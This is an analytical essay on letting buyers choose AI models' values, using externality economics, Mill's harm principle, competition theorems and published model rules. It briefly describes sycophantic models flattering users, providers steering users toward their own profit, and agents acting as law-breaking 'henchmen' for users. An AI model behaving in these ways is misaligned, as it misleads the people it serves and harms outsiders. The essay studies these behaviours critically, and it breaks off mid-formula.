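# Effects on Non-Customers When Buyers Choose the Values of AI Models

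## What buyers weigh and what they leave out

An AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions, writes text and increasingly carries out tasks for its users. Its maker decides, as far as current training methods allow, which requests it helps with, what it recommends, and what it says about matters on which people disagree. The dispositions behind this behaviour are the model's values. People want different values in a model, and one proposal is to let customers decide. Users who find a model preachy or reckless can switch to a rival, so models whose values please buyers gain users and revenue, while the others lose them or change. This process is the market selection of values. A buyer is any person, firm or government that chooses a model, whether they pay for it or use it free.

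A purchase can also affect third parties, people who had no part in choosing the model. Someone may use a model to defraud a pensioner, to fill a website with false reviews that others read, or to decide how to vote, which affects other voters. On the buyer-choice view, competition for buyers is still the best way to settle model values, and ordinary law can deal with harm to others. On the limits view, buyers should choose within limits that protect third parties. Under the stronger authority objection, buyers have no right to settle, by purchase, matters that affect people who had no say. How much these positions differ depends on which effects buyers leave out of their choice and who bears them.

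### How a model gets its values

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of responding to requests. They then ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the first model towards answers the second model scores highly.

Companies also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI (2024) released a first draft of its Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour, in May of that year. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The model should generally write a mocking "roast" for a user who asks for one, despite a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help with a bomb whatever its other instructions.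 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it directly in training. Claude generates example conversations and ranks possible responses in line with the document, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. The rules keep changing after release, and OpenAI cites lessons about user preferences and public feedback as reasons for its revisions.

Buyers can influence this process by subscribing or cancelling, which shows a company what sells, and by rating answers, which gives it material for further training. Large customers also choose suppliers and negotiate terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has worked hard to position Claude as the safer choice for enterprises, and that its products are popular with firms that want to automate coding and research without risking their own operations. Such firms are paying mainly for their own safety.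 This overlaps with the safety of strangers, but a firm that would never ask for a fraudulent email gains little by buying a model that refuses to write one.

The companies' documents do mention people other than customers. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to prevent serious harm "to users or others". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists harm minimisation as one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another, care, as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. Anthropic ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness to users and to the businesses that build on Claude. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as a ban on serious help with a bioweapon.

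Outside the hard rules, though, the defaults lean towards the user. OpenAI's hard rules cover catastrophic risk, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to subvert the order of authority among instructions. They mostly don't cover lawful help that has negative effects on other people. OpenAI's own example is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. The company considers a structured plan the correct answer, and considers it a violation to first ask the user to justify the venture ethically. Its reason is that training a model to obey or refuse according to OpenAI's view of the social good would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a serious reason, but the policy also gives most of the weight to the user's wishes in these requests, and the people who will breathe the smoke have no say in the conversation.

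### Consumer sovereignty

The appeal to customers rests on an older principle, consumer sovereignty, which holds that buyers' choices should decide what firms produce. The economist William Harold Hutt coined the phrase in the 1930s. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt called the consumer sovereign as long as he has not, as a citizen, given political institutions the power he can exercise through his "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". Hutt offered consumer sovereignty as an ideal for judging economic systems and based it on the importance of liberty. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt paid only passing attention to consumer welfare or efficiency, and that his real subject was the exercise of power in a free society.

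Hutt's phrase combined two ideas that fit poorly together when purchases affect third parties. One is an analogy between buying and voting. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that the market is a democracy in which every penny gives a right to vote, and Ludwig von Mises later took up the comparison. Under this analogy, only people who spend money on a product, or withhold it, have a vote on what it is like. The other idea is John Stuart Mill's "sovereignty of the individual over himself", which, according to Desmarais-Tremblay, Hutt recast in economic terms. Mill was asking where a person's authority over his own life ends and society's begins. A purchase that affects only the buyer falls within the individual's authority. But people also buy things that change other people's lives, and Mill's phrase does not obviously justify those purchases.

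### Externality, and what does not count as one

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described cases in which one person, while performing a paid service for another, incidentally helps or hurts others, and nobody can collect payment from those who gain or enforce compensation for those who lose. Later economists called such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on third parties and that neither the price nor the buyer's choice reflects. Pigou's examples include factory smoke that damages a town's buildings and adds to its washing bills, and a new building that takes the light from the houses opposite. His closest case to AI models is alcohol, because much of the harm comes from what some buyers do after the sale, as it does when a model helps its user commit fraud. Following George Bernard Shaw, Pigou wanted to count the cost of the extra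 police and prisons that drinking makes necessary against the drink trade. Pollution from generating a data centre's electricity is also an externality, but it comes from producing the service, whatever values the model has.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. They observe that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive product claims and disinformation. The organisations that deploy the models may face consequences only when they are legally liable.

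To internalise an externality is to make the person who causes it bear its cost or receive its benefit. In an example from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a neighbour's crops, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if its meat is worth more than that $3 plus his other costs. But Coase argued that harm is reciprocal: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." He therefore objected to economists after Pigou treating the problem as one of restraining whoever does the harm. Similarly, an AI model's refusal that protects a stranger also harms the user who wanted help, often for an innocent purpose. An externality is therefore a reason to compare the two losses, and either may be larger. Coase added that the parties could bargain to reach the better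 result if bargaining cost nothing, a condition that is hard to meet when the affected people are numerous or unknown.

Many complaints about AI models do not concern externalities. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted. If flattery leads a user to put his savings into a bad business, he bears the loss. He may fail to foresee it, which is a real weakness in the case for buyer choice, but better information or a better contract with the company could help him. Pigou pointed out that changing a contract cannot, in the same way, remedy harm to someone outside it. A single answer can do both kinds of damage. For example, a model that assures a man that his former partner secretly wants to hear from him misleads him and can lead him to bother her.

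A loss that works only through prices is different, because the buyer's gain normally offsets it. Suppose a translator charges 100 for a job that costs her 40 in time and expenses. She would accept as little as 40, so a model displaces her only if it does the job for less. Her client then saves more than the 60 she loses. Pigou used this reasoning against people who wanted railways to compensate canal owners, and he called the opposite view a "specious fallacy". The translator is still worse off, and a society may decide to help her, but her loss is not an extra cost to society that the client left out. Later economists added that gains and losses may not cancel where markets are incomplete, for example where some people cannot borrow or insure.

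Disapproval is the hardest case. If one person reads violent fiction that a model wrote for him in private, and his neighbour hates the thought of it, the neighbour's distress is as real as a financial loss. Pigou allowed, on a wider definition of social product, that one person's consumption can reduce another's pleasure, as when a new model of car spoils an enthusiast's enjoyment of his old one. But counting distaste for other people's private conduct as a cost would give every onlooker a claim against every choice, and would eliminate the liberty on which Hutt based consumer sovereignty. Excluding this distaste therefore rests on a moral judgment about privacy, which economics alone does not supply. The exclusion no longer applies once the output is shared. A sexual image of an identifiable woman, for example, injures her whatever anyone thinks of the man who made it.

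### The permissive and the restrained model

The model buyers prefer can produce less total value once effects on outsiders are counted. In a simple example, two models cost the same to run and sell at the same price. The permissive one, which helps with nearly anything, is worth 10 a month to each of a million users. The restrained one, which declines some requests that endanger others, is worth 9. Each user of the permissive model also causes 3 a month of harm to outsiders, while the restrained model causes them none.

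Let b(m) be the monthly worth of model m to its user, p(m) its price, and E(m) the cost that one person's use of it puts on outsiders. The user picks the model with the largest

b(m) − p(m).

Competition keeps the price close to the cost of running the model, so p(m) also measures the resources that each subscription takes up. The total value per user, counting everyone, is

b(m) − p(m) − E(m).

When prices are equal, p(m) doesn't affect the choice, so the user compares 10 with 9 and takes the permissive model. Including the loss of 3 to outsiders, that model is worth 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 9 for the other. If a million users choose the permissive model, they gain 1 million a month and outsiders lose 3 million. The total is 2 million a month lower than if they had chosen the other model, even though no user has made a mistake and no company has misread its customers.

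A charge of 3 on each user of the permissive model makes the user's own sum match the one that includes non-customers. The user now compares 7 with 9 and switches. Any charge above 1 would make this user switch, but the charge is set at the full 3 because users differ. A security researcher to whom the permissive model is worth 14 would pay the charge and keep the model, and she should, because 14 − 3 = 11 is still more than 9. A ban would lose that gain of 2.

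Concern for others could partly replace a charge. Suppose a user gives a stranger's loss some fraction of the weight he gives his own. At one third, he is indifferent between the models, since 10 − 1 = 9. Above one third, he switches without any charge. But he would need to know about the loss and roughly how large it is.

The same gap has the opposite sign when outsiders benefit. Pigou, borrowing from Henry Sidgwick, gives the example of a lighthouse that guides ships without any convenient way to collect a toll from them, and adds that lamps at the doors of private houses also light the street. Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and markets supply too little of such goods for that reason. A well-informed public is a public good. Suppose a third model checks the factual claims in anything its user means to publish and flags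 the false ones. Users find this slow and slightly irritating, and value the model at 8. Readers who never see the false claims gain 3 per user, so E(m) is −3.

| Model | Worth to the user, b | Cost to outsiders, E | Total, b − E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Restrained | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fact-checking | 8 | −3 | 11 |

Users rank the three models in the reverse order of their totals. A bounty of 3 on the fact-checking model would raise its value to its users from 8 to 11, above the restrained model's 9. Pigou proposed this pairing of taxes and bounties for cases where private and social product diverge.

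### Who bears the effects

The example treats E as a known sum of money that is the same for every user. Actual effects on outsiders come in at least three kinds, and some fit that assumption much better than others.

It fits best where the harm falls on identifiable people: the target of a fraud, the owner of a computer that an attacker breaks into, or the women whose photographs were turned into sexual images by users of the chatbot Grok. The loss is often heavy and falls on a few people, who usually learn of it. Investigators can often trace the harm from the victim to the user. Tracing it from the user to the model is harder, because a forged letter doesn't show which system drafted it and the forger might have written it without help. The company's records of the conversation may show that the model helped. Where they do, a court can estimate E and decide who should receive it.

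Changes in shared public discourse spread the loss across everyone who relies on the same news, reviews and argument. Each person loses a little, no single output accounts for the loss, and researchers can detect it only by comparing populations or periods. Buyers bear part of this loss too, but each buyer's share of the loss from their own use is too small to give them a reason to switch. Suppose all 300 million people in a population use the permissive model, and each person's use causes a loss of 3 that is spread evenly over all of them. Everyone gains 10 from the model and loses 3, ending up with 7, when everyone could have had 9 if they had all switched. But a person who switches alone gives up 1 and spares herself only a hundred-millionth of a unit.

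When an AI model influences an election or another collective decision, it affects everyone bound by the result through other people's votes, including people who have never used a chatbot and children and others who cannot vote. The size of the effect does not grow steadily with the number of users. Suppose 10 million people vote, one million of them use a particular model, and it shifts a net 1% of those users from one candidate to the other. The margin moves by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, which changes who governs only if the election is close. The influence is hard to trace to individual voters because they may not know what swayed them and their ballots are secret. There is also no agreed sum to charge for it, because voters on the winning side would count the same shift as a benefit.

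## The case for letting buyers choose

People who use the same AI model often want opposite things from it. A crime novelist wants a convincing poisoning scene, while a school librarian may want a model that declines to write one. A devout user wants advice that takes her faith as given, and an atheist would find the same advice useless. A company or regulator that picks one set of values for everybody therefore imposes a loss on those who would have picked another. Suppose half of all users value a blunt model at 10 a month and a cautious one at 4, and the other half value them the other way round. If a regulator allows only one, users get 7 on average. If companies sell both, every user gets 10. That loss of 3 per user is as large as the harm that the permissive model did to outsiders in the earlier example, and anyone who wants to overrule buyers has to count it.

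An authority could try to match models to people, but it would need to know what each person wants and why. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners cannot have this knowledge, because it is spread among individuals and much of it is revealed only by their choices. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, applies this argument to AI in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He cites Alain Bertaud's point that urban planners cannot know why a household prefers one location to another. Similarly, a model may get a question about lethal doses from a nurse, a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, and often only the person asking knows which.

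Choice also has a value that does not depend on who knows best. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, traces the liberal insistence on freedom of choice to autonomy and dignity as well as to what choosers know, much as Hutt based consumer sovereignty on liberty. Buyers make mistakes, including ones that harm their future selves. Sunstein's remedy is "Choice Engines", AI tools that help people overcome missing information and their own biases while leaving the decision to them. The law might authorise or require such tools. A defender of buyer choice can therefore admit that users sometimes pick a sycophantic model and still prefer to help them choose rather than decide for them.

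Competition may also correct mistakes sooner. If one company's model lectures its users, they can leave at once, and its rivals' customers are unaffected. An official rule that made models lecture would affect everyone until it was repealed. Krier describes millions of people working with their own AI systems as a "massive parallel experiment" and contrasts this with a single central system, where a failure would be catastrophic.

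### Krier's nested layers

Krier writes mainly about AI agents, models that act for a user by negotiating, buying or scheduling. He asks whom an agent should be loyal to, and proposes nested layers of governance as the answer.

The outermost layer is the law. An agent must not help its user commit fraud, disable a hospital's computers, hire a killer or obtain materials for a bioweapon, however he customises it. Within the law, competing providers set their own rules. A provider may have its agent refuse subjects it thinks harmful to its brand or community, and a customer who finds the rules too strict can go elsewhere. The individual is at the core, and should have great freedom to tune the agent to his own values, with complete privacy and control over the profile it builds of him. For a tenant whose agent negotiates his rent, the law would rule out forged references, the provider might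 rule out threats, and the tenant would decide how hard to bargain.

Krier expects competition in the middle layer to turn agents into "powerful and loyal advocates for their users" because customers can easily leave. A growing number of developers offer general-purpose models, costs are falling, and many other firms can modify models that they run on cloud services. Leaving a chatbot is also much easier than leaving a social network, because a chatbot's usefulness depends little on who else uses it. As switching becomes nearly effortless, Krier thinks, users will quickly identify and abandon agents that exploit them.

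These conditions may not hold. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) starts from the platforms that already stand between people and what they want, such as Amazon in shopping and Google in search. These platforms profit from what passes through them, often by collecting personal data or capturing attention for advertisers. To make agents work for their users, the paper recommends broad public access to computing power and independent models, open standards that let systems work together, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. If it is right, competition produces loyal agents only where public policy keeps the market open. Krier partly agrees, suggesting vouchers and a "right to an agent" for cases where market forces fall short.

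### How rivals' biases can cancel

A company may want its model to steer users towards outcomes that suit the company. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition can serve a user well even if every company has this motive. In their model, a user must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact, and several AI providers have information about it that she lacks. Each provider first fixes how its AI will converse. The user then consults the AIs and acts. Everyone's utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for them, depends on her action and on the unknown fact.

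Their central condition uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for the three corners of a triangle it is the whole triangle. A utility function can also be treated as a point, because it is a list of numbers, one for each possible outcome.

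Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies built or sponsored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug A would do a patient 0.6 units of good and drug B 0.5, and that the doctor cares only about the patient. Each company also wants good treatment, but gains an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug.

| Utility of | Drug A | Drug B |
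|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Company A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Company B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Company B prefers the worse drug. But the average of the companies' utilities is exactly 0.1 higher than the doctor's utility for both drugs, and adding the same amount to every option doesn't change anyone's ranking. Apart from that constant, the doctor's utility lies in the convex hull of the companies' utilities, although neither company has the same utility as the doctor.

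In general, let u be the user's utility and U₁ to Uₖ the utilities of k providers. The condition requires weights w₁ to wₖ and a constant c such that, for every action a and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The number ε is the largest remaining gap between the weighted average and the user's utility. The weights must exist, but nobody has to know them.

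The guarantee is that in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own AI while the others keep theirs, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε. The proof is short for the case where she tries all the AIs and then uses only the best one for her. If she got less than the guarantee, any provider could win her over by offering the perfectly aligned AI. No provider would gain from doing so in equilibrium, so each provider's expected utility under the aligned AI is no higher than it is now. The same must hold for any weighted average of their utilities. But one such average stays within ε of the user's own utility, so she could gain at most 2ε from the aligned AI, which is a contradiction. In the drug example, if the models steered the doctor to drug B for a patient who needed drug A, company A would gain by offering honest advice, as would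 company B in the reverse case.

This works only if the providers' biases offset each other, so competition does not cancel a bias they all share. Suppose the doctor could also prescribe nothing, which earns neither company a bonus. The companies' average then favours both drugs over no treatment by 0.1, and the smallest possible ε is 0.05. The doctor could do up to 0.1 worse than with honest advice, perhaps by prescribing a drug to a patient who needed none.

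Other versions of the theorem change what the user does. If she consults every provider before acting, the guarantee requires that a perfectly aligned AI could teach her which action is best. If she reports her beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often, without always choosing the best, a looser requirement is enough. All versions assume that providers commit to fixed behaviour and reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game, and that the user draws correct conclusions from what the AIs tell her. Collina and colleagues call the analysis highly stylised and list these assumptions among its limits. The analysis also leaves out revenue, which drives the market selection of values. Its providers care about what the user does, whether or not she picks them, and earn nothing from being picked. Revenue would probably give them another reason to please users, but the theorem does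 not show that.

The researchers also tested how often the convex hull condition might hold. They had a language model score the morality of 1,000 short scenarios and treated its scores as one person's values. They then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to imitate imperfect attempts to capture those values. The best weighted average of the 100 attempts had about 52% less error than the best single attempt. When the target was people's average film ratings, the best weighted average had about 71% less error. On opinion surveys of Americans, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers came closer to individual respondents' answers than any single model's did. In small simulated markets of up to six providers, the user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and a second provider usually helped her considerably.

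These tests provide little evidence about commercial motives. Rewordings of one prompt err in different directions by accident, whereas rival firms may all want users to spend more time with AI. Other formal work is less encouraging about competition. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) reports an earlier result that making individual prediction models more accurate can lower overall social welfare when their makers compete.

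### Many users and personalised models

Buyer choice is attractive because users disagree, and a theorem about one user, or about many who all want the same thing, leaves that disagreement out. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to users with different utilities, where providers care about what all the users do. Under a condition called weak market alignment, each provider's utility is approximately a sum of parts, one for each user, and each user's utility is approximately a weighted combination of the parts that concern her across providers. This can describe drug companies that each want as many doctors as possible to prescribe their product and care about some doctors more than others.

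If providers can personalise a model's behaviour for each user, then in every equilibrium each user gets nearly what she would get from a perfectly aligned model that had only the information all the providers share. The earlier proof applies to each user separately, because a provider can win over one badly served user without changing what anyone else receives.

Without personalisation, competition can fail every user. In a small version of their example, two users each need to pick the right answer out of 20, and both providers know it. The right answer is worth 1 to a user, and giving up is worth 0.1, which is better than guessing. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 2 gives up. Provider 2 gets 1/3 if user 2 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 1 gives up. If each provider must offer the same model to everybody, informing one user informs both. A provider that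 reveals the answer gets 1/3, while one that withholds it gets 2/3 if its rival also withholds it. Both therefore withhold it, and each user gets 0.1. If the providers could personalise, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform user 2.

Collina and colleagues' guarantee of good results from shared models requires strong market alignment, in which each provider's utility is approximately a weighted combination of the users' utilities. It also requires further conditions, for instance that a provider can reveal everything it knows. Even then, one new user with different preferences can ruin the result for the others, which does not happen when models are personal. On American survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers, the weak condition fitted better as the researchers added models. The strong condition's errors were 30–40% larger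 than the weak condition's. Some groups remained harder to serve than others, and among political groups the very conservative were consistently the hardest.

Personalisation complicates Krier's argument about switching. A provider can tailor its model only if it knows the user, and someone who has spent a year teaching an agent her preferences loses that work when she leaves, unless she can take her profile with her. Switching costs can therefore be near zero only if users have the control over their profiles that Krier wants for them.

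### When competition works and outsiders lose

Both sets of theorems measure how well users do. Each user's utility depends on her own action and the state of the world, and Collina and colleagues state that other users' actions do not affect it. Their examples of actions that providers may care about include voting for a political candidate, which affects everyone the winner governs, but the formulas have no term for that effect or for people who use no model.

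In the earlier example, the permissive model is worth 10 to its users and the restrained model 9, but the permissive one does 3 of harm to outsiders. In the theorems, a perfectly aligned model is the one that serves the user best, so the benchmark is 10. (Dividing every number by 10 would fit the theorems' scale of 0 to 1.) Suppose one company cares only about its users and values the models as they do. A second company also counts the harm to outsiders, so it values the permissive model at 7 and the restrained one at 9. The user's utility is identical to the first company's, so it lies in the convex hull and ε is 0. The user therefore gets the full 10 in every equilibrium. The second company may still offer the restrained model, but users will not choose it. The theorem's guarantee holds, yet users choose the model with the lower total value, 7 rather than 9.

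The outcome could differ if every company counted the harm. Their utilities would then be 3 below the user's for the permissive model and equal to hers for the restrained one. The smallest possible ε would be 1.5, and the guarantee would drop to 10 − 3 = 7. The restrained model could survive, since it gives the user 9 and no company would want to win her over with the permissive one. But a single new company that cared only about users would end this restraint, and the prospect of revenue, which the theorem leaves out, would tempt the existing companies to offer the permissive model too. A wider variety of providers makes the theorem's condition easier to meet, but also makes it less likely that companies can protect outsiders through their own restraint.

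The theorems also hold for users who care about outsiders. If users gave outsiders' losses enough weight to rank the restrained model first, competition would supply it. But the theorems take users' preferences as given, so they are not evidence that users care that much.

### What reliance on the law commits defenders to

Defenders of buyer choice can reply that protecting outsiders is the law's job, and that they never claimed competition would do it. Krier compares an agent to a word processor, whose user is still liable for writing a fraudulent cheque with it. When the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin asked him about alignment in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he said that he prefers the term "intent following", and that an AI which follows its user's intent can still cause harm if the intent is bad. He would rely mostly on laws, norms and other systems outside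 the model to discourage or punish bad conduct, as they do among people.

This reply is consistent, but it makes the case for buyer choice depend on how well the law protects non-customers. Krier's examples are crimes, which he thinks existing statutes largely cover. He admits gaps, such as how to establish criminal intent when an agent was involved and how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and deploy it. Lawful harm is a bigger problem. A business plan for a tobacco company is legal, and so is much misleading political argument, so the law does not stop a model from helping with them. For lawful side effects such as noise and fumes, Krier hopes that agents will one day bargain on behalf of the people affected.

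Some harms also require the law to restrict models themselves. Krier accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and that the state must set absolute boundaries on what agents may do where the risk is catastrophic. These boundaries limit which model values buyers can choose. A defender of buyer choice who accepts them agrees in principle with supporters of the limits view, but disagrees with them about how many other harms justify a limit.

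Someone must also decide what the law protects, for example whether a person has a right to make noise or his neighbour a right to quiet. Krier calls this a "normative, collective choice" and leaves it to democratic politics. The arguments from diversity and local knowledge therefore count against letting an official dictate a model's tone or opinions, but not against every imposed value, because the outermost layer consists of rules that bind people who reject them.

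Finally, the law can check the market only if the market does not shape the law too much. Voters and legislators also use AI models, and Krier imagines personal agents that deliberate about policy for citizens and negotiate compromises with millions of other agents. The values that buyers chose in the middle layer would then influence the laws in the outermost layer.

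## The case for buyer choice within limits

Krier accepts limits on models where the risk is catastrophic, and supporters of buyer choice within limits apply the same reasoning to more kinds of harm. They want buyers to decide how blunt, funny, devout or left-wing a model is, because people disagree about these things and mostly live with the results of their own choice. They think rules that protect non-customers should hold no matter how much the customer offers to pay.

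### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for this limit in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. By power he meant public opinion as well as legal penalties. The principle gives users a good deal of freedom, since a model that swears at its user or shares his politics does not harm anyone else.

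Mill did not extend the principle to selling. He called trade a social act, because a seller affects the interests of other people, and he defended free trade on the separate ground that it makes goods cheap and good. On his view, liberty supports a person's control over how a model talks to him, but the case for letting a company sell any model it likes depends on the results.

Harm alone is also not enough to justify interference. Someone who wins a job in an open competition harms the people who lose, and Mill thought society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. He asked whether the conduct injures an interest the other person has a right to, or creates a definite risk of such an injury.

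Suppose a user asks for an insulting poem about a senator. The senator may dislike it, but he has no right to be free from mockery, so the choice belongs to the user. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court similarly held that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. The ruling would not protect a poem that knowingly and falsely accused the senator of taking a particular bribe, if readers would take the accusation as fact.

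A fake intimate image of a neighbour is a much easier case. Almost everyone would recognise her interest in controlling sexual pictures of herself as a right, and she did not agree to give it up. Even if the user promises to keep the image to himself, he can send it to anyone, and she has no way of checking. That is a definite risk in Mill's sense, so a limit can apply before anyone shares the picture.

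One-sided campaign material is a harder case. A leaflet that lists a candidate's failures and omits her successes may lose her votes, but so may any effective leaflet against her. Mill concluded that the law should leave alone people who suppress facts or misstate the other side's case, largely because they so often do it in good faith. By his test, a model may write the leaflet for a user, but it may not forge a recording of the candidate or write a notice giving her supporters the wrong polling date. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) draws almost the same line for commerce, allowing a model to draft a persuasive sales pitch but not to make up a customer's testimonial. However, Mill's test examines one act at a time, so it is little help if ten million one-sided leaflets together damage public debate but no single leaflet does noticeable harm.

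### Limits and charges

In the earlier example, users of the permissive model paid a charge of 3 for the harm they caused. Under a limit, a buyer still picks the model with the largest b(m) − p(m), its worth to him minus its price, but only from models that satisfy the rules. He cannot get a forbidden model by paying more.

Suppose the user values the fake image at 50 and it does the neighbour 40 of harm. If he faced a charge of 40, he would pay it, and the total would be 10 higher than without the image. Most people would not think this settles the matter, because she never agreed to sell. If the image violates her right, only her consent can make it acceptable. Charges suit modest harms that money can repair, while limits suit serious wrongs to particular people and dangers so large or uncertain that nobody can put a sensible figure on E, the cost to outsiders.

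A ban on permissive models would also stop security researchers who have good uses for them. Mill considered a similar problem with poisons, which people buy for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He proposed that sellers record the buyer's name, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that honest buyers could still buy poison but a murderer would leave evidence. A developer could likewise open its security tools only to researchers who identify themselves.

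Kazeev and Phan would make competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, the objective of training, and treat factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that the model may not trade away for it. Within these limits, users would be free to choose among legitimate values. The limits are stricter than Mill's principle would justify, because they also protect users from themselves. A user who wants a model to tell him that his failing business is thriving harms mainly himself, so Mill would have allowed it.

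### Law that binds the agent

Kazeev and Phan's reason for including lawfulness fits the harm principle. They argue that most lawbreaking is self-interested conduct, such as fraud, theft and bribery, that shifts costs onto others. They add that where bribery is an ordinary way of getting things done, a model that followed local preferences would face pressure to help users manage their informal payments. Customer satisfaction would then indicate that the model was doing harm.

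In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. They point out that a bookkeeper whose boss tells her to falsify the accounts may refuse because she risks prison herself, and that such refusals protect the public. An AI agent has no fear of prison, so it could become what they call an "AI henchman", loyal to its user and willing to break the law for them. They suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as persons with rights. Their case is strongest for government, where officials who refuse unlawful orders are a check on abuse of power.

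Krier's outermost layer also forbids an agent to commit crimes for its user, but he would rely mostly on punishing bad conduct. Punishment deters only people who expect to be caught, while an agent that refuses to commit crimes also protects the victims of people who expect to get away with it. The drawback is that the model has to judge what is legal, often after hearing only one side and without knowing who is asking. If it declined whenever a crime was possible, it would refuse many innocent users.

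The law also leaves gaps. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime in the United States to publish a fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without their consent, but it does not ban making one and keeping it private. An agent that followed only this statute could create a fake intimate image of the neighbour and then refuse to post it. Some laws also harm outsiders. Kazeev and Phan point out that some governments require models to affirm particular claims, so a developer must obey or leave the market. They object less to laws that require silence, such as Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which search engines must delist some results about a person. A developer can comply with those laws and disclose that it has left something out.

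### Rules developers keep for every customer

Developers can fill some of these gaps with rules that no customer can switch off. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "doesn't violate the safety codes that protect others". Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest and considerate towards the other party when it negotiates for a user, though it does not represent that party's interests.

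For ambiguous requests, the constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. One way to make this precise is to let q be the fraction who mean harm, B the benefit to each honest user, H the harm each dishonest one would do, and d the share of that harm that would not happen without the model's help. Answering does more good than harm if

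(1 − q)B > qdH.

Suppose one in 1,000 people asking means harm, an answer is worth 2 to each of the others, and the harm would be 1,000. If the information is easy to find elsewhere, d might be 0.05. The left side is then about 2 and the right side 0.05, so the model should answer. If the harm were 10 million, as with a weapon that could kill many people, the right side would be 500 and the model should refuse, even though 999 of the 1,000 people mean no harm. The constitution likewise states that some requests are too dangerous to grant even if only one person in a million would misuse them.

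OpenAI's rules on campaign material partly agree with Mill. The 2025 editions of its Model Spec let a model write political content for a broad audience, but not content aimed at manipulating the views of particular people or demographic groups. A model could therefore write the leaflet, but not a version that plays on the fears of recently widowed pensioners. The company's usage policies also ban non-consensual intimate content. Its published rules are less clear about the poem, because the Model Spec's example of a permissible roast involves a user who asks to be roasted, whereas a senator has not consented. The user's wishes should still prevail here, because satire of politicians is valuable and free political speech is important, but this justification does not rest on consent.

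These documents bind OpenAI and Anthropic only as far as the companies choose. Both companies revise them, and each decides what counts as harm to others. Anthropic's constitution also sets few absolute limits, so the model has to weigh most harms itself in each conversation. Strangers harmed by a weak rule, or by a model's bad judgment under a good one, have no part in these decisions.

### Bounds on personalised models

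Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, consider models that adapt to each user. Such models could accommodate a wider range of values than one set of defaults, but they could also help a user produce misogynistic comments in bulk or run a fraud that exploits the model's information about the targets. The paper proposes a three-tier scheme that includes both law and company rules, in which no lower tier may override a higher one.

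The law forbids some content outright, such as incitement to genocide or images of child abuse. Within the law, developers set their own limits on risky or disputed behaviour. One might allow "anti-woke" jokes and far-left or far-right opinions, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users decide the rest, including reading level, style and what the model remembers. Kirk and colleagues think it may be acceptable for a user to have a rebellious or anti-woke model, but that a racist or extremist one risks significant harm to others and to society.

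The scheme resembles Krier's nested layers, and it has a weak point in the middle. Kirk and colleagues expect developers' bounds to differ, and they list profit among the motives for setting them. For a customer this variety is an advantage. For a victim it means that the loosest developer matters most. Let A be everything that is lawful and technically possible, and let D₁ to Dₖ be what each of k developers permits. A customer who stays with developer 1 can get whatever is in both A and D₁. A customer who is willing to switch can get

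A ∩ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ),

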